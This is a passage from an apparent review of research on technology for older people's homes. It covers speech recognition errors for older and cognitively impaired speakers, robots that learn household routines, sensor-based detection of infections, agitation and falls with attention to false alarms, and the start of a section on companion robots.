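The phone agents and chatbots in these two tests received text. A voice assistant usually has to turn speech into text first, and any mistake at this stage affects everything that follows. The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, misses or invents, divided by the number of words spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives the best system's rate as about 2 per cent for people reading aloud and 5 to 12 per cent for spontaneous speech.

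In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognisers on English speakers aged 50 and above and found low error rates, from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. But a group that starts at 50 is a poor guide to people in their eighties. On recordings of conversations among very old Chinese speakers, the same systems got 18.6 to 52.6 per cent of the characters wrong. The two sets differ in language, age and probably style of speech, so we can't attribute the difference to age alone.

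*WildElder* (2025) found that errors among its Chinese speakers were fairly stable from age 70 to 85 and rose markedly after that. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that current systems still fall short on older adults' speech in its English and Chinese recordings.

Dementia makes a larger difference to speech recognition. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) took recordings of 83 older people reading out commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as one to turn off the bedroom light, and ran them through two of the smaller versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The error rate was about 12 per cent for people without cognitive impairment, 14 per cent for those with mild impairment and 32 per cent for those with dementia. Age had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for cognitive impairment. People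 with dementia spoke more quietly and less steadily, and both features were associated with more errors.

Most of the extra errors were in commands to control devices. People with dementia did about as well as the others at setting reminders. So a woman with dementia might set a reminder to take her tablets but fail to turn on the light.

These figures probably understate the difficulty, because the participants read from a script and did not have to find their own words. The researchers also left out four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands. The larger of the two Whisper models made fewer errors, and the improvement was greatest for people with dementia, so better systems may narrow the gap. But a gap remained in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a German study that used a still larger version of Whisper. Whisper's error rates ranged from 9 to 18 per cent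 depending on the task, and were lowest for healthy speakers, higher for those with mild impairment and highest for those with dementia.

A stroke can weaken the muscles used for speech, which slurs words, or damage the ability to use language, a condition called aphasia. Commercial systems handle mild slurring well but moderate slurring much less well, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025).

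In *SONIVA database* (2026), Sanguedolce, Price and colleagues tested a medium-sized Whisper model on stroke survivors describing pictures and found an error rate of 43.62 per cent. Training the model on recordings of other survivors cut this to 21.93 per cent. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a larger improvement for single words, with 71 per cent fewer errors on patients' speech. But Sanguedolce and colleagues caution that the gains on single words did not carry over to other sets of recordings.

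The words a system misses can be the important ones. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a comparison of four systems on the speech of people with aphasia. The best had a median error rate of about 21 per cent, and all four tended to drop verbs. If a woman asks an assistant to turn off the stove and the verb is dropped, the assistant receives only a mention of the stove.

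Short replies are a particular problem for a system that offers help by asking a question. Someone asked "Were you looking for something?" may answer in two or three words, which gives a speech recogniser little to work with. Tay and colleagues found error rates of 38.7 to 73.9 per cent for English utterances of fewer than six words, from speakers in general. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model they tested, did worst on these short utterances, although it got only 0.7 per cent of words wrong for English speakers over 50.

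The pattern also appears in real homes. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025) tested Amazon's transcription service on recordings of home-care patients. The error rate was 26 per cent for clinicians' visits and 19 per cent for phone calls, but 39 per cent for utterances of four to eight words.

Speech recognition errors also increase with distance from the microphone. When Tay and colleagues simulated a speaker 4 to 16 metres away, the average error rate on English sentences read aloud rose from 4.1 to 15.8 per cent. Systems can also output words that fit the sentence but were never said, as in Tay and colleagues' example of "can" becoming "can't". If the woman at the cupboard calls out that she has taken her tablets and the assistant records that she hasn't, it may remind her to take them again.

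## Learning a household's routine and acting on it

A system that knows a person's habits can ask fewer questions, so it has fewer chances to mishear the answers. Its starting probabilities can also reflect that person's routine instead of an average one. Much of a routine is visible in the movement of objects. If a bowl goes from the cupboard to the table at ten past eight most mornings and the milk follows ten minutes later, a robot could bring the milk before the person gets up to fetch it.

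To learn a household's routine and act on it, a robot has to record which objects move and when, group the moves into goals, predict the next goal and its time, and then fetch or place things ahead of time. GAP (Grounding, Anticipation, and Planning) does all of this. Patel and Chernova built it to work at the highest of their three levels of initiative, where nobody tells the robot the goal. It has run only in simulation, and its only input is a list of object movements, with no images or sound.

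### One breakfast, step by step

On one of the simulated mornings, the resident takes a bowl from the cupboard to the table at 8:10. Oatmeal, milk and a spoon follow at 8:20. The oatmeal and milk go back at 8:30, the bowl and spoon go into the sink at 8:40, and by 8:50 they are in the cupboard again. The resident also moves the television remote from the sofa to its stand at 8:10. GAP learns from mornings like this as follows:

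1. It names the goals. The language model GPT-4o mini reads the day's moves, divides them into episodes and gives each a name. It reuses names from earlier days where it can. If the resident has cereal on some days and oatmeal on others, "cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It can leave out a stray move, such as the one with the remote.
2. It learns the usual order. For each goal, GAP builds a network of moves that records how often one follows another and how long after the start each one happens.
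3. It works out the current goal. GAP keeps 1,000 competing guesses about what the resident is doing. When the bowl reaches the table, it scores each guess by how well it explains the move, which could continue something already under way, start something new or have no clear purpose. This is a form of Bayes' rule, with priors from the resident's own past.
4. It predicts the next goal. Another model, trained on the order and times of past goals, estimates what the resident will do after breakfast and when, in ten-minute steps.
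5. It chooses a move. GAP lists moves that would help with the current goal or the next one, such as taking the milk to the table. It favours moves that are due soon, need no earlier step with the same object, and resemble ones the resident has accepted before. If the resident has just rejected a move, GAP becomes less likely to repeat it that day.

GAP only watches for the first five days, and it retrains every five days after that.

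It also learns how early to act. At first, it may place an object up to 30 minutes before the resident would. Each success lengthens this limit by just under two minutes, and each placement that the resident undoes or changes shortens it by just over three. These changes cancel out when one placement in three fails. A woman who hates reminders would probably not tolerate that many failures, so a version for her home would need a stricter target.

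### Why recorded behaviour flatters a robot

Researchers usually score such systems offline, against a record of what people did when no robot was present. If the robot wrongly moves the bowl to the counter, it loses a point, but the bowl is back in its recorded place for the next prediction. In a real home, the bowl stays on the counter, and the resident may have to look for it or may decide to eat there and bring the milk and spoon over too. The morning then differs from those the robot learned from, so its next prediction is more likely to be wrong.

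Patel and Chernova model mathematically how such errors compound. The robot starts with some probability of making an error at each step, and every error raises that probability by a fixed amount. If the probability starts at 10 per cent and each error adds one percentage point, the robot is wrong at every step once it has made 90 errors. This takes about 235 steps on average, or a little over two days if each step lasts ten minutes and the robot works from six in the morning until midnight.

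This assumes that nothing ever brings the error rate back down. In practice, a person can put things back and a robot can learn from being corrected. The model shows how a robot's performance could collapse, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

Good help can also change a person's routine, which makes the robot's record of it out of date. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, that person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot trained only on the old breakfasts can't predict what to fetch for the new one.

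A closed-loop test with three simulated households measures the effect of a person's reactions. The routines cover several weeks and come from patterns that members of the public supplied online. When the robot moves an object unexpectedly, GPT-4o mini determines whether the resident leaves it there, puts it back, or carries it to where it will be needed next.

They tested two earlier methods. SLaTe-PRO, which Patel and Chernova developed with a colleague in 2023, learns patterns in activities and object movements. Its F1 score fell from 0.634 offline to 0.216 with the reacting resident. STREAK, a 2025 method from another group, fell from 0.677 to 0.002. Its designers built it to cope with changing habits, but in this test its own mistakes caused many of the changes.

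### Work saved and work created

An F1 score doesn't measure how much effort a robot saves, so Patel and Chernova use two other measures. Net actions saved is the number of moves the resident no longer has to make, minus the extra moves needed to undo the robot's mistakes. Perturbed actions are moves the resident still makes, but from a different starting place because the robot has moved the object. The table gives both as percentages of the moves the resident would have made alone. It also includes a scripted resident, who never responds to the robot directly and collects each object at the usual time from wherever it is.

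| System | Net saved, reacting resident | Perturbed, reacting resident | Net saved, scripted resident | Perturbed, scripted resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| System that knows the future | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

With STREAK, a reacting resident had to make about 260 moves for every 100 they would have made alone. GAP's scores imply that it spared the resident roughly 26 moves in every 100 and created about eight new ones. Even a system that knew every future move saved only 44.4 per cent of moves, because the resident often makes several within ten minutes and the robot can't make them all first.

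Whether GAP's help is worth having depends on how much trouble a misplaced object causes. If dealing with one takes as much extra effort as x ordinary moves, the overall benefit per 100 moves with the reacting resident is 17.7 − 11.7x, which falls to zero when x is about 1.5. A healthy person may see the bowl on the counter straight away, but a woman with a poor memory might search three cupboards for it, and she would then be better off without the robot.

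The plain language model, also GPT-4o mini, received up to 14 days of past moves at each step and had to predict what the resident would need next. Patel and Chernova conclude that a language model's general knowledge does not produce well-timed, personal help without a structure like GAP's. The comparison supports this for GPT-4o mini, since GAP uses the same model to name goals and does far better. But GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the test included no stronger one, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

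The results also depend heavily on which simulated resident is used. STREAK and the plain language model created a lot of work for the reacting resident but saved the scripted one about a fifth of their moves. GAP did best of the real methods with both residents, so its lead seems fairly solid within this simulation. The size of its benefit is much less certain, because nobody knows which resident is more like a real person.

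### What the simulated resident never does

The reacting resident immediately notices every unexpected move and knows every object they will move in the next two hours. A person in another room may not notice that the bowl is missing until she wants it. If her memory is poor, the robot's placement of objects might also change her plan. For example, if she ate at half past seven but finds a bowl, a spoon and milk on the table at ten past eight, she may eat again, and GAP would count the placement as accepted.

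This test counts every move equally, so sparing someone a walk with a heavy pot counts no more than bringing the remote. Saving an older person one lift or one trip upstairs could matter more than saving them ten small errands. The simulated resident also never falls ill, loses strength or takes up a new activity. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that the simulated reactions need checking against real users over long periods.

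### Remembering one person's habits

In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) filmed one user on five days as they ate cereal at a desk, worked on a laptop, wiped their mouth and left. Each recording lasted about four minutes. The robot's six possible tasks included bringing the milk, putting away the bowl and throwing out the used wipe.

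Once a second, a vision-language model receives recent images and a written memory of the routine, then names a task or does nothing. The memory divides the routine into phases, each with its own cues and responses, so the robot responds to an empty bowl by bringing cereal before the meal and by taking the bowl away afterwards. At the end of each day, the same model reviews the recording with step-by-step reasoning switched on and revises the memory.

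By the fifth day, the system's F1 score for bringing milk was 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the same model without a memory. Memory helped because an image of someone pouring cereal doesn't show whether that person takes milk. It made much less difference for bringing the cereal (0.78 with it, 0.73 without), because the scene gave a better clue. The average delay before the system first chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one.

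As the system learned the habits, it became more likely to act when it shouldn't. On the first day, it correctly did nothing in 90 per cent of the moments that needed no help, but by the fifth day this had fallen to 74 per cent. It sometimes acted when the user briefly handled an object without taking the usual next step. Lee and colleagues say it would often be better to ask the user in such cases, but their system can't ask. They scored these predictions offline, so the results don't show how the user would have reacted to the false alarms.

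*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) describes GLOBE, a system that counts how often one activity or object has followed another. If the most likely next object has a probability below 50 per cent, GLOBE sends the leading candidates to a language model, GPT-4.1, which picks one, instead of asking the resident.

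They tested it offline on the same simulated households, with 65 days for learning and 10 for testing. Counting alone scored 0.72, adding the language model raised this to 0.73, and SLaTe-PRO scored 0.74. The counts took about eight seconds to compute, while SLaTe-PRO needed more than three hours of training. A simple method can therefore predict a regular routine about as well as a complicated one.

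When the researchers added object movements caused by tidying, pets or toddlers, GLOBE beat SLaTe-PRO by 0.05 to 0.20. This matters in real homes, where a visiting grandchild can move many of the things in a kitchen. But GPT-4.1 receives only the current activity, the recent objects and the candidates. It can choose a cup because cups go with breakfast, but it has no information about whether a particular person wants one that day. SLaTe-PRO's collapse in the closed-loop test also shows that an offline score of 0.73 is weak evidence that a system will work in use.

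### Predicting steps and slips in the kitchen

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Preference-Based Sequence Prediction*, Tecson, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether a language model can learn how someone prepares a meal. They want to help older people with mild cognitive impairment, but the 17 participants were healthy adults aged 19 to 82 (average age 37). Each made a salad five times and a peanut butter and jam sandwich five times, without a recipe. GPT-4o had to predict each next step.

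For the salad, the system was right 54 per cent of the time on a person's first attempt, with no examples from anyone else. After seeing two of that person's attempts, it was right 84 per cent of the time, and after four, 86 per cent. Adding examples from the other 16 people raised its accuracy on the first attempt to 64 per cent but lowered it on the fifth from 86 per cent to between 80 and 82 per cent. A system could therefore start with other people's habits and drop them once it has seen a few of the person's own meals. However, the participants repeated the task as part of a study, and people may vary more over months at home.

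Predicting what someone will do next is different from working out what she should do next. If she usually forgets to turn off the stove, an accurate model of her routine will predict that she leaves it on. To help her, a system also needs some standard for when a meal is finished and the kitchen is safe.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers then studied the mistakes older people make. In 2024, according to LeadingAge, an American association of organisations that serve older people, they put cameras in apartments at two retirement communities in Pittsburgh. Volunteers cooked spaghetti, broccoli and other food without further instructions, while the researchers deliberately distracted them. Tecson (2025) reports in *Towards Personalized Assistive Systems* that the volunteers often forgot items or went to places unrelated to the meal.

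Tecson used these findings to build a detector in which a language model identifies such mistakes and prompts assistance. Tecson reports that it performed strongly on both synthetic and real data, and the team presented the approach in *Knowing When to Help* (Tecson, Erickson and Simmons, 2026). Detecting mistakes at home is difficult because a detour may have a good reason. Someone who leaves the stove for the window may have lost track of the meal, or may want to let the steam out.

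Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis instead gave people explicit instructions, so they had a standard for comparison. The university's *AI ‘CHEF’ could help those with cognitive declines complete home tasks* (2026) reports that more than 100 people, with and without self-reported cognitive decline, made oatmeal on a stove under an overhead camera. Occupational therapy students watched and gave cues when someone made an error or the water boiled over. The therapy team also recorded the errors so the researchers could check the system against that record.

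The system, *CHEF-VL*, uses one vision-language model to recognise actions and another to track the state of the kitchen, and combines the two to correct misrecognised actions. The team says it needs more work before people can use it in real life. At home, it would also need a standard other than those instructions, because a woman who has made oatmeal her own way for fifty years may never have followed them.

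### When the routine changes

In *One-Class Classification-Based Real-Time Activity Error Detection in Smart Homes* (2016), Das, Cook and colleagues trained programs on older people's normal activity patterns and treated departures from those patterns as possible times to prompt the person. This approach needs no list of errors, but people often depart from their usual patterns without making a mistake. In Wang and colleagues' tests with generated household errors, a detector that looked for unusual sequences of actions raised an alarm in 81 per cent of the episodes that contained no error. Another program, which compared the person's actions with an efficient plan, raised one in 62 per cent of those episodes.

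A lasting change is harder still to interpret. Suppose the 81-year-old woman has had porridge every morning for years and now has only tea. She may have gone off porridge, run out of oats, developed a sore tooth, lost her appetite because of a new medicine, become too low to cook, or started forgetting to eat. These all look the same in a log of object movements, because the bowl stays in the cupboard. If she has gone off porridge, the robot should stop bringing the bowl. If she is forgetting breakfast, seeing the bowl on the table might remind her to eat. If she has lost her appetite, someone should find out why.

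Lee and colleagues tested how quickly their system adapted when the user switched to a new routine, which included taking vitamins instead of eating cereal. On the first day, the system did worse with its old memory than with no memory. After a single nightly revision, it did about as well as a system that had learned only the new routine. That speed is useful if the user has chosen the change, but if an older woman has started to forget breakfast, the same kind of revision could remove breakfast from the robot's memory within days.

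GAP has a similar weakness. It gives more weight to recent days and chooses the weighting that best predicts the newest behaviour. If a woman slowly does less for herself, GAP can keep predicting her day accurately, so its scores would not show that anything was wrong.

One remedy would be for the robot to keep two records, a short one for deciding what to bring tomorrow and a long one that it never overwrites, so that someone could compare this month with the same month last year. The long record would reveal the change but not its cause. Small errors in everyday tasks could help identify the cause. In *When and how did you go wrong?*, Divers, Ham and colleagues (2021) coded very small errors that 25 older and 48 younger adults made during an everyday task, and they argue that such errors may be a reliable measure of mild difficulties linked to cognitive ageing. If the woman also starts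 reaching for the wrong drawer, the change is more likely to be a symptom than if she still makes her tea as easily as before. But Mckniff and colleagues found that such errors are only weakly related to memory scores, so they couldn't establish the cause.

She might be able to explain it herself by saying the oats ran out. If her memory is failing, though, the robot would need her son or a carer to check her answer.

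The robot's help can also hide a decline. Once it puts out the bowl, spoon and milk every morning, the record no longer shows whether she could do this herself. A robot could leave her some of the steps, such as fetching the spoon, which would show whether she still manages them and give her a reason to keep doing them. But the scoring system counts each step the robot does as an action saved, so this robot would score worse than one that did everything.

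## Home sensors that try to detect illness and distress early

A change in an older person's routine can be an early sign of illness. If the 81-year-old woman usually goes to the bathroom once a night and now goes five times, she may have a urinary tract infection. These infections are common in old age and can lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. People with dementia often can't describe their symptoms, so an infection may go unnoticed until they need hospital care. Researchers have therefore tried to use sensors around the home to detect infections and other kinds of illness and distress.

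### From a motion sensor to a phone call

Palermo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TIHM*, published data from the homes of 56 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment in England, covering about 50 days each. The system in those homes worked like this:

1. Motion and door sensors registered movement around the home. In 17 of the homes, a mat under the mattress recorded sleep, breathing and heart rate.
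2. Once a day, the person or a carer measured blood pressure, pulse, temperature, weight and body water with devices that sent in the results.
3. Software checked the measurements against fixed limits, such as a pulse below 55 or above 100. Every six hours, a statistical model also checked for signs of agitation.
4. When the software raised an alert, a monitoring team contacted the household to find out what had happened.

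An earlier system from the same project, described in *Machine learning methods for detecting urinary tract infection* (Enshaeifar, Zoha and colleagues, 2019), went beyond fixed limits. It used three months of data to learn each household's usual movements in the morning, afternoon, evening and night. It raised an infection alert only if a rare pattern and a high temperature occurred within 24 hours of each other. In one case, an 87-year-old man who was normally asleep late at night was wandering around the house, and his temperature had risen. A urine culture confirmed an infection, and he received early treatment.

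### Predicting infections

Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, analysed 27,828 person-days of data from 117 people with dementia. They had 258 urine samples from 64 of these people, 81 of which confirmed an infection. An infection lasts longer than a day, so they assumed each result also held for the three days before and after the sample.

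The best model was a simple weighted sum of signals from three days of data. In people whose data it had not trained on, it identified 65.3 per cent of infected days (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 70.9 per cent of infection-free days (its specificity). It did about as well four days before the urine sample, which could help a doctor act sooner.

The strongest signals were bathroom visits, the breathing rate at night and the number of previous infections. A faster heart rate and more waking at night also raised the estimated risk. Part of the model's success comes from medical history, since the number of previous infections indicates who is prone to them but not whether anything has changed this week.

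Capstick and colleagues then divided the model's risk estimates into three groups: green for up to 30 per cent, amber for 30 to 80 per cent, and red for above 80 per cent. Sensitivity rose to 74.7 per cent and specificity to 87.9 per cent with the same model, because these figures leave out the amber days, when its estimates were least certain.

Amber days were also the most common, making up 69 per cent of days when the researchers ran the model on everyone's data for about eight weeks. Another 25 per cent were green and 6 per cent were red. If every day of a woman's infection was amber, she would count as neither a success nor a failure. The sensitivity of 74.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean the system would catch three infections in four.

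### Why most infection alerts would be wrong

A carer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often infections occur in the group being monitored.

Suppose that 1 per cent of monitored person-weeks contain an infection, and that the system rates each week once, as red or green, with the accuracy given by the better pair of figures. Out of 1,000 weeks, 10 contain an infection, and the system catches about 7 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 12.1 per cent of the other 990 weeks, or about 120. About 7 of the 127 alerts are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 6 per cent.

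The 1 per cent is an assumption, but the two studies allow rough estimates of the real figure. In the earlier trial, 11 per cent of participants had an infection within six months, which is about 0.4 per cent of person-weeks if each had only one infection. The 81 confirmed infections in the 2024 study equal about 2 per cent of person-weeks.

| Weeks with an infection | True alerts per 1,000 weeks | False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Positive predictive value |
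|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (earlier trial) | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| 1% (assumed) | 7 | 120 | 6% |
| 2% (2024 study) | 15 | 119 | 11% |

Capstick and colleagues report a much higher figure, 77 per cent. But infections were present on about a quarter of the labelled days in their test data, a far higher share than in ordinary weeks, partly because an earlier program had helped choose whom to test.

Results from real use fit the lower estimates better. In the 2019 trial, the monitoring team followed up 41 alerts from Enshaeifar and colleagues' program, and urine tests confirmed 6 infections. A simpler program that used only temperature and bathroom visits also found 6, but from 153 alerts. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been right, because not everyone had a urine test.

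At a base rate of 1 per cent, a nurse who monitors 100 people would receive about 13 alerts a week, of which fewer than one, on average, would indicate a real infection. If a daughter received alerts about her mother, the first ten would more likely than not all be false. People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue, so the daughter may ignore a later alert that is real.

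Such a system can still be worthwhile if responding to an alert imposes little burden. With a positive predictive value of 6 per cent, an alert is worth acting on only if the benefit of responding to a real infection is at least 16 times the burden of responding to a false alarm. A phone call could easily meet this standard. Giving antibiotics after every alert would not, because 16 in 17 of the people treated would have no infection.

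The phone call also helps the nurse decide whether to order a urine test. Suppose her questions pick out 80 per cent of real infections and rule out 80 per cent of false alarms. If the answers point to an infection, its probability rises from 6 to 20 per cent, and a urine test makes sense. Without the sensors, the nurse would have to ring 100 people, rather than 17, to reach one with an infection.

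### Agitation and delirium

The same traffic-light scheme works better for problems that occur more often. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) used sensor data from 63 people with dementia. Each week, research staff asked the participants or their carers about restlessness, irritability, resistance to care and aggression. Their answers identified 242 weeks with agitation and 270 without.

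The model's sensitivity was 71.3 per cent and its specificity 75.3 per cent. After the researchers set aside the amber weeks, these rose to 76.4 and 90.3 per cent. If one week in five contained agitation (again an assumption), about two red alerts in three would be right. The infection model has similar error rates but far more false alarms for each true alert, because infections are rarer.

This model detects agitation over the past eight days instead of predicting it for the next few. It is meant to save staff from contacting every household each week. But 49 of the 63 people lived with others, usually a carer who would already have noticed the agitation. The model could be more useful for people who live alone, though few of them took part.

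In weeks when people were agitated, they woke more at night, had slower minimum breathing rates and had brighter rooms. Bafaloukou and colleagues built a tool that lets a clinician change one condition and see the new estimated probability of agitation. When they raised one person's evening bathroom temperature from 18.8 to 22 degrees in the tool, the estimate fell from 81 to 48 per cent. This doesn't show that a warmer bathroom would calm anyone. The researchers point out that agitation may cause the brighter rooms, because agitated people who wander at night may turn on the lights. They plan a clinical study to test such changes.

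The evidence on delirium is much weaker. Delirium is sudden, fluctuating confusion that often has a physical cause, such as an infection. *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in the TIHM data, but only 13 of the 56 people had enough data to analyse. Two programs compared each day with the ten days before it, using agitation, sleep, vital signs, likely infections and how unpredictably the person moved between rooms.

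Nobody had recorded which people actually had delirium, so the study couldn't measure how often either program was right. The researchers set both programs to flag about 15 per cent of days, so the number of flagged days doesn't show how common delirium was. The programs agreed on only 29 of the 126 days that at least one of them flagged as unusual. Random flagging would have produced about 12 days flagged by both, so the programs detected some of the same changes.

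Doctors can diagnose delirium with a checklist that includes inattention and disorganised thinking. The sensors offered a rough substitute for only three of the ten items that Mou and colleagues list, and inattention and disorganised thinking were not among the three. A neighbour who talked to the woman for five minutes might notice that she kept losing track of the conversation, which no motion sensor can detect.

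### Fall detectors in real use

A fall should be easier to detect than an infection because it is a single event with a clear physical trace, and in laboratories it is. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a device that separated simulated falls from sitting, lying down and jumping with 100 per cent accuracy in a test with seven people. But Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* that models trained on recorded data perform notably worse in real conditions.

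The table shows how three fall detectors performed when people used them in daily life. The results come from *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* and *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection*.

| Detector | Amount of use | Falls detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn sensor, 16 older people | 15,500 hours | 12 of 15 | About 760 |
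| Worn sensor, 9 care home residents | 214 hours | 1 of 1 | 10 |
| Smartphone | 2,070 days | 27 of 37 | 35 |

The first sensor raised about 63 false alarms for each fall it caught. The smartphone did far better, with 27 of its 62 alerts correct, but its users fell about once every eight weeks. For someone who falls once a year, the same phone would raise about six false alarms a year, and only about one in nine alerts would be correct.

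A detector that listens for falls did worst. *In home evaluation of the neo care artificial intelligence sound* reports that everyday household noises set off the device 4,930 times and real falls 9 times. Its users still felt more secure with it, which is a real benefit but poor evidence that the device works.

False-alarm rates given as percentages can also mislead. *TaFall* (2026) describes a heat sensor that ran for 27 days in four rooms of two care facilities, with a false-alarm rate of 0.00126 per cent. That would mean one false alarm about every eight weeks if the system made one judgement a minute, or about one a day if it made one a second. At one judgement a minute, a rate of 2 per cent would mean about 29 false alarms a day.

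In an earlier example, an emergency call was justified if the chance of a real fall was at least 5 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the first sensor's alarms were real falls, so it would be better to ask the person before calling anyone. The prototype robot dog in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) does this. If it detects signs of a fall, or someone lying down or with their eyes closed, it starts a 60-second check that the person can end by saying "okay" or pressing a button. But dozing on the sofa is enough to start a check, and someone who sleeps through it or doesn't hear it can't cancel the emergency response. The designers suggest that the robot could take account of the time of day and whether the person is on a bed or sofa.

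There is also little evidence that detectors make people safer. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of research in hospitals and long-term care, found nine studies that measured how often people fell. Only one reported a significant reduction, and the review concludes that the evidence does not confirm fewer falls or injuries. Counting falls is a hard test for a device that reacts after a fall. For someone who lives alone, the main benefit would be getting help sooner, which a count of falls doesn't measure.

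### What happened when councils used sensors

Public services are already installing home sensors. People's Daily's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that more than 600 older people who live alone in a district of Hefei, China, have door sensors and smoke detectors. If a door sensor registers nothing for 24 hours, a community worker is alerted. This is a fixed rule, like a timer, but it is easy to understand and could save someone who has collapsed. AsiaOne's *Living alone, but not alone* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot in Kuala Lumpur will put radar and heat sensors in up to 50 homes to detect falls and unusual inactivity.

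The most informative evaluation, *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025), covered three English councils and drew on interviews with 51 staff and other professionals, along with 19 people who used the sensors or cared for someone who did. Many interviewees thought that the sensors helped people stay independent and reassured their families. One family used the graphs to persuade a specialist to investigate a man's poor sleep. In another case, a care provider argued for more paid care, saying that a client regularly stayed up until two in the morning, but the sensors showed the client in bed at eleven.

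These accounts describe how people felt and what they did, but they can't show whether the sensors prevented illness or saved money. The researchers had planned a full economic analysis but couldn't get the data. In one council, care for people with sensors initially cost about £1,005 a week, compared with £725 for similar people without them. The difference probably reflects who received the sensors, since the figures come from the start of their care.

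The work also changed but did not disappear, because relatives had to check an app, replace batteries and decide what an alert meant. One staff member said that the data "just gives you a start", and that someone still had to find out what was happening. Some families added video cameras to make sense of the graphs.

### A departure from a pattern, without the reason

These systems detect a change from what is normal, but that is only the first step in understanding the situation, because the same data can have several causes. Five bathroom visits in a night could mean that a woman has an infection, that a new tablet is making her pass more water, or that her granddaughter is visiting.

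Visitors and pets also caused several of the false infection alerts in Enshaeifar and colleagues' trial, even though the program ignored the front-door sensor because guests set it off so often. The sensor maker Milesight's *Factors Affecting Accuracy* warns that the company's radar may mistake a pet, a robot vacuum cleaner or a low oscillating fan for a person who has fallen. Equipment failures can resemble a change in behaviour. On 14 June 2019, recorded movement in the TIHM homes dropped sharply because a server had failed.

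In a shared home, the system may be unable to identify whose behaviour has changed. Of the 56 people in the TIHM data, 41 lived with a partner, and the motion sensors recorded both. Bafaloukou and colleagues compared each household with its own past, assuming that carers are healthy and have stable routines. If a husband who cares for his wife starts getting up at night because of his prostate, the system may report a problem with her. A mat under one side of the mattress avoids some of this confusion, and Capstick and colleagues found that it significantly improved their results. One of the English councils mostly limited its sensors to people who lived alone.

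An emergency can also look normal in the sensor data. One daughter told Wherton and colleagues that her mother had left the house one afternoon, which looked ordinary in the data. The daughter knew this was highly unusual in the circumstances, and it did need an emergency response. Adjusting the alert level would not have caught this, because the sensors had recorded nothing strange.

More information could rule out some explanations. A language model with access to the woman's calendar and prescriptions might find the granddaughter's visit or the new tablet, though none of the infection, agitation and delirium studies tried this. Other reasons are known only to the person. A son in the English evaluation saw that his mother's front door had been open for several minutes and rang her. She had been looking to see who was passing. He told her not to do it again, but also concluded that she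 was lonely.

*Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns* (Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino, 2023) describes a prototype designed around conversations of this kind. It shows a carer which feature of the day was unusual, such as when an activity started or how long it lasted, and lets the older person decide whether to explain it. The five older adults and five professional carers who watched a demonstration liked the idea but did not use the prototype at home. The prototype would be of little use with someone too confused to answer.

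## Voice assistants and companion robots in older people's homes

Home sensors can detect that an older woman got up five times in the night, but a voice assistant or companion robot can also ask her why. Companion robots help mainly by talking, reminding and keeping company. Thousands of older people now live with such assistants and robots, many of which speak without being spoken to. In most of the systems researchers have described, this speech consists of scheduled prompts. The main exception is ElliQ, whose maker has not published its method.

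| System | What it senses | What starts its unprompted speech | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ, a tabletop robot | Camera, microphone, touch screen | Someone entering the room, set times, and an undisclosed algorithm | Details about the user and their reactions to past suggestions |
| Hyodol, a doll-like robot | Touch, movement, speech | Mostly set times | Logs of answers and use, which carers can see |
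| Google Home with added medication reminders | Speech | Set times | Nothing from earlier conversations |
| Robin, an assistant on Amazon's Alexa speakers | Speech | Two times a day that the user picks | A profile of hobbies and preferences, and the user's reminders |
| ARC, a voice assistant on a tablet | Speech | Nothing, because the user opens each session | Health questionnaires and summaries of earlier sessions |

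### How ElliQ decides to speak

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp beside a touch screen. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics began selling it in 2022. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the price as $250 to start and at least $40 a month, though New York and other places have programmes that provide it free. A press release from Intuition Robotics (2026) also mentions reimbursement across Washington State.

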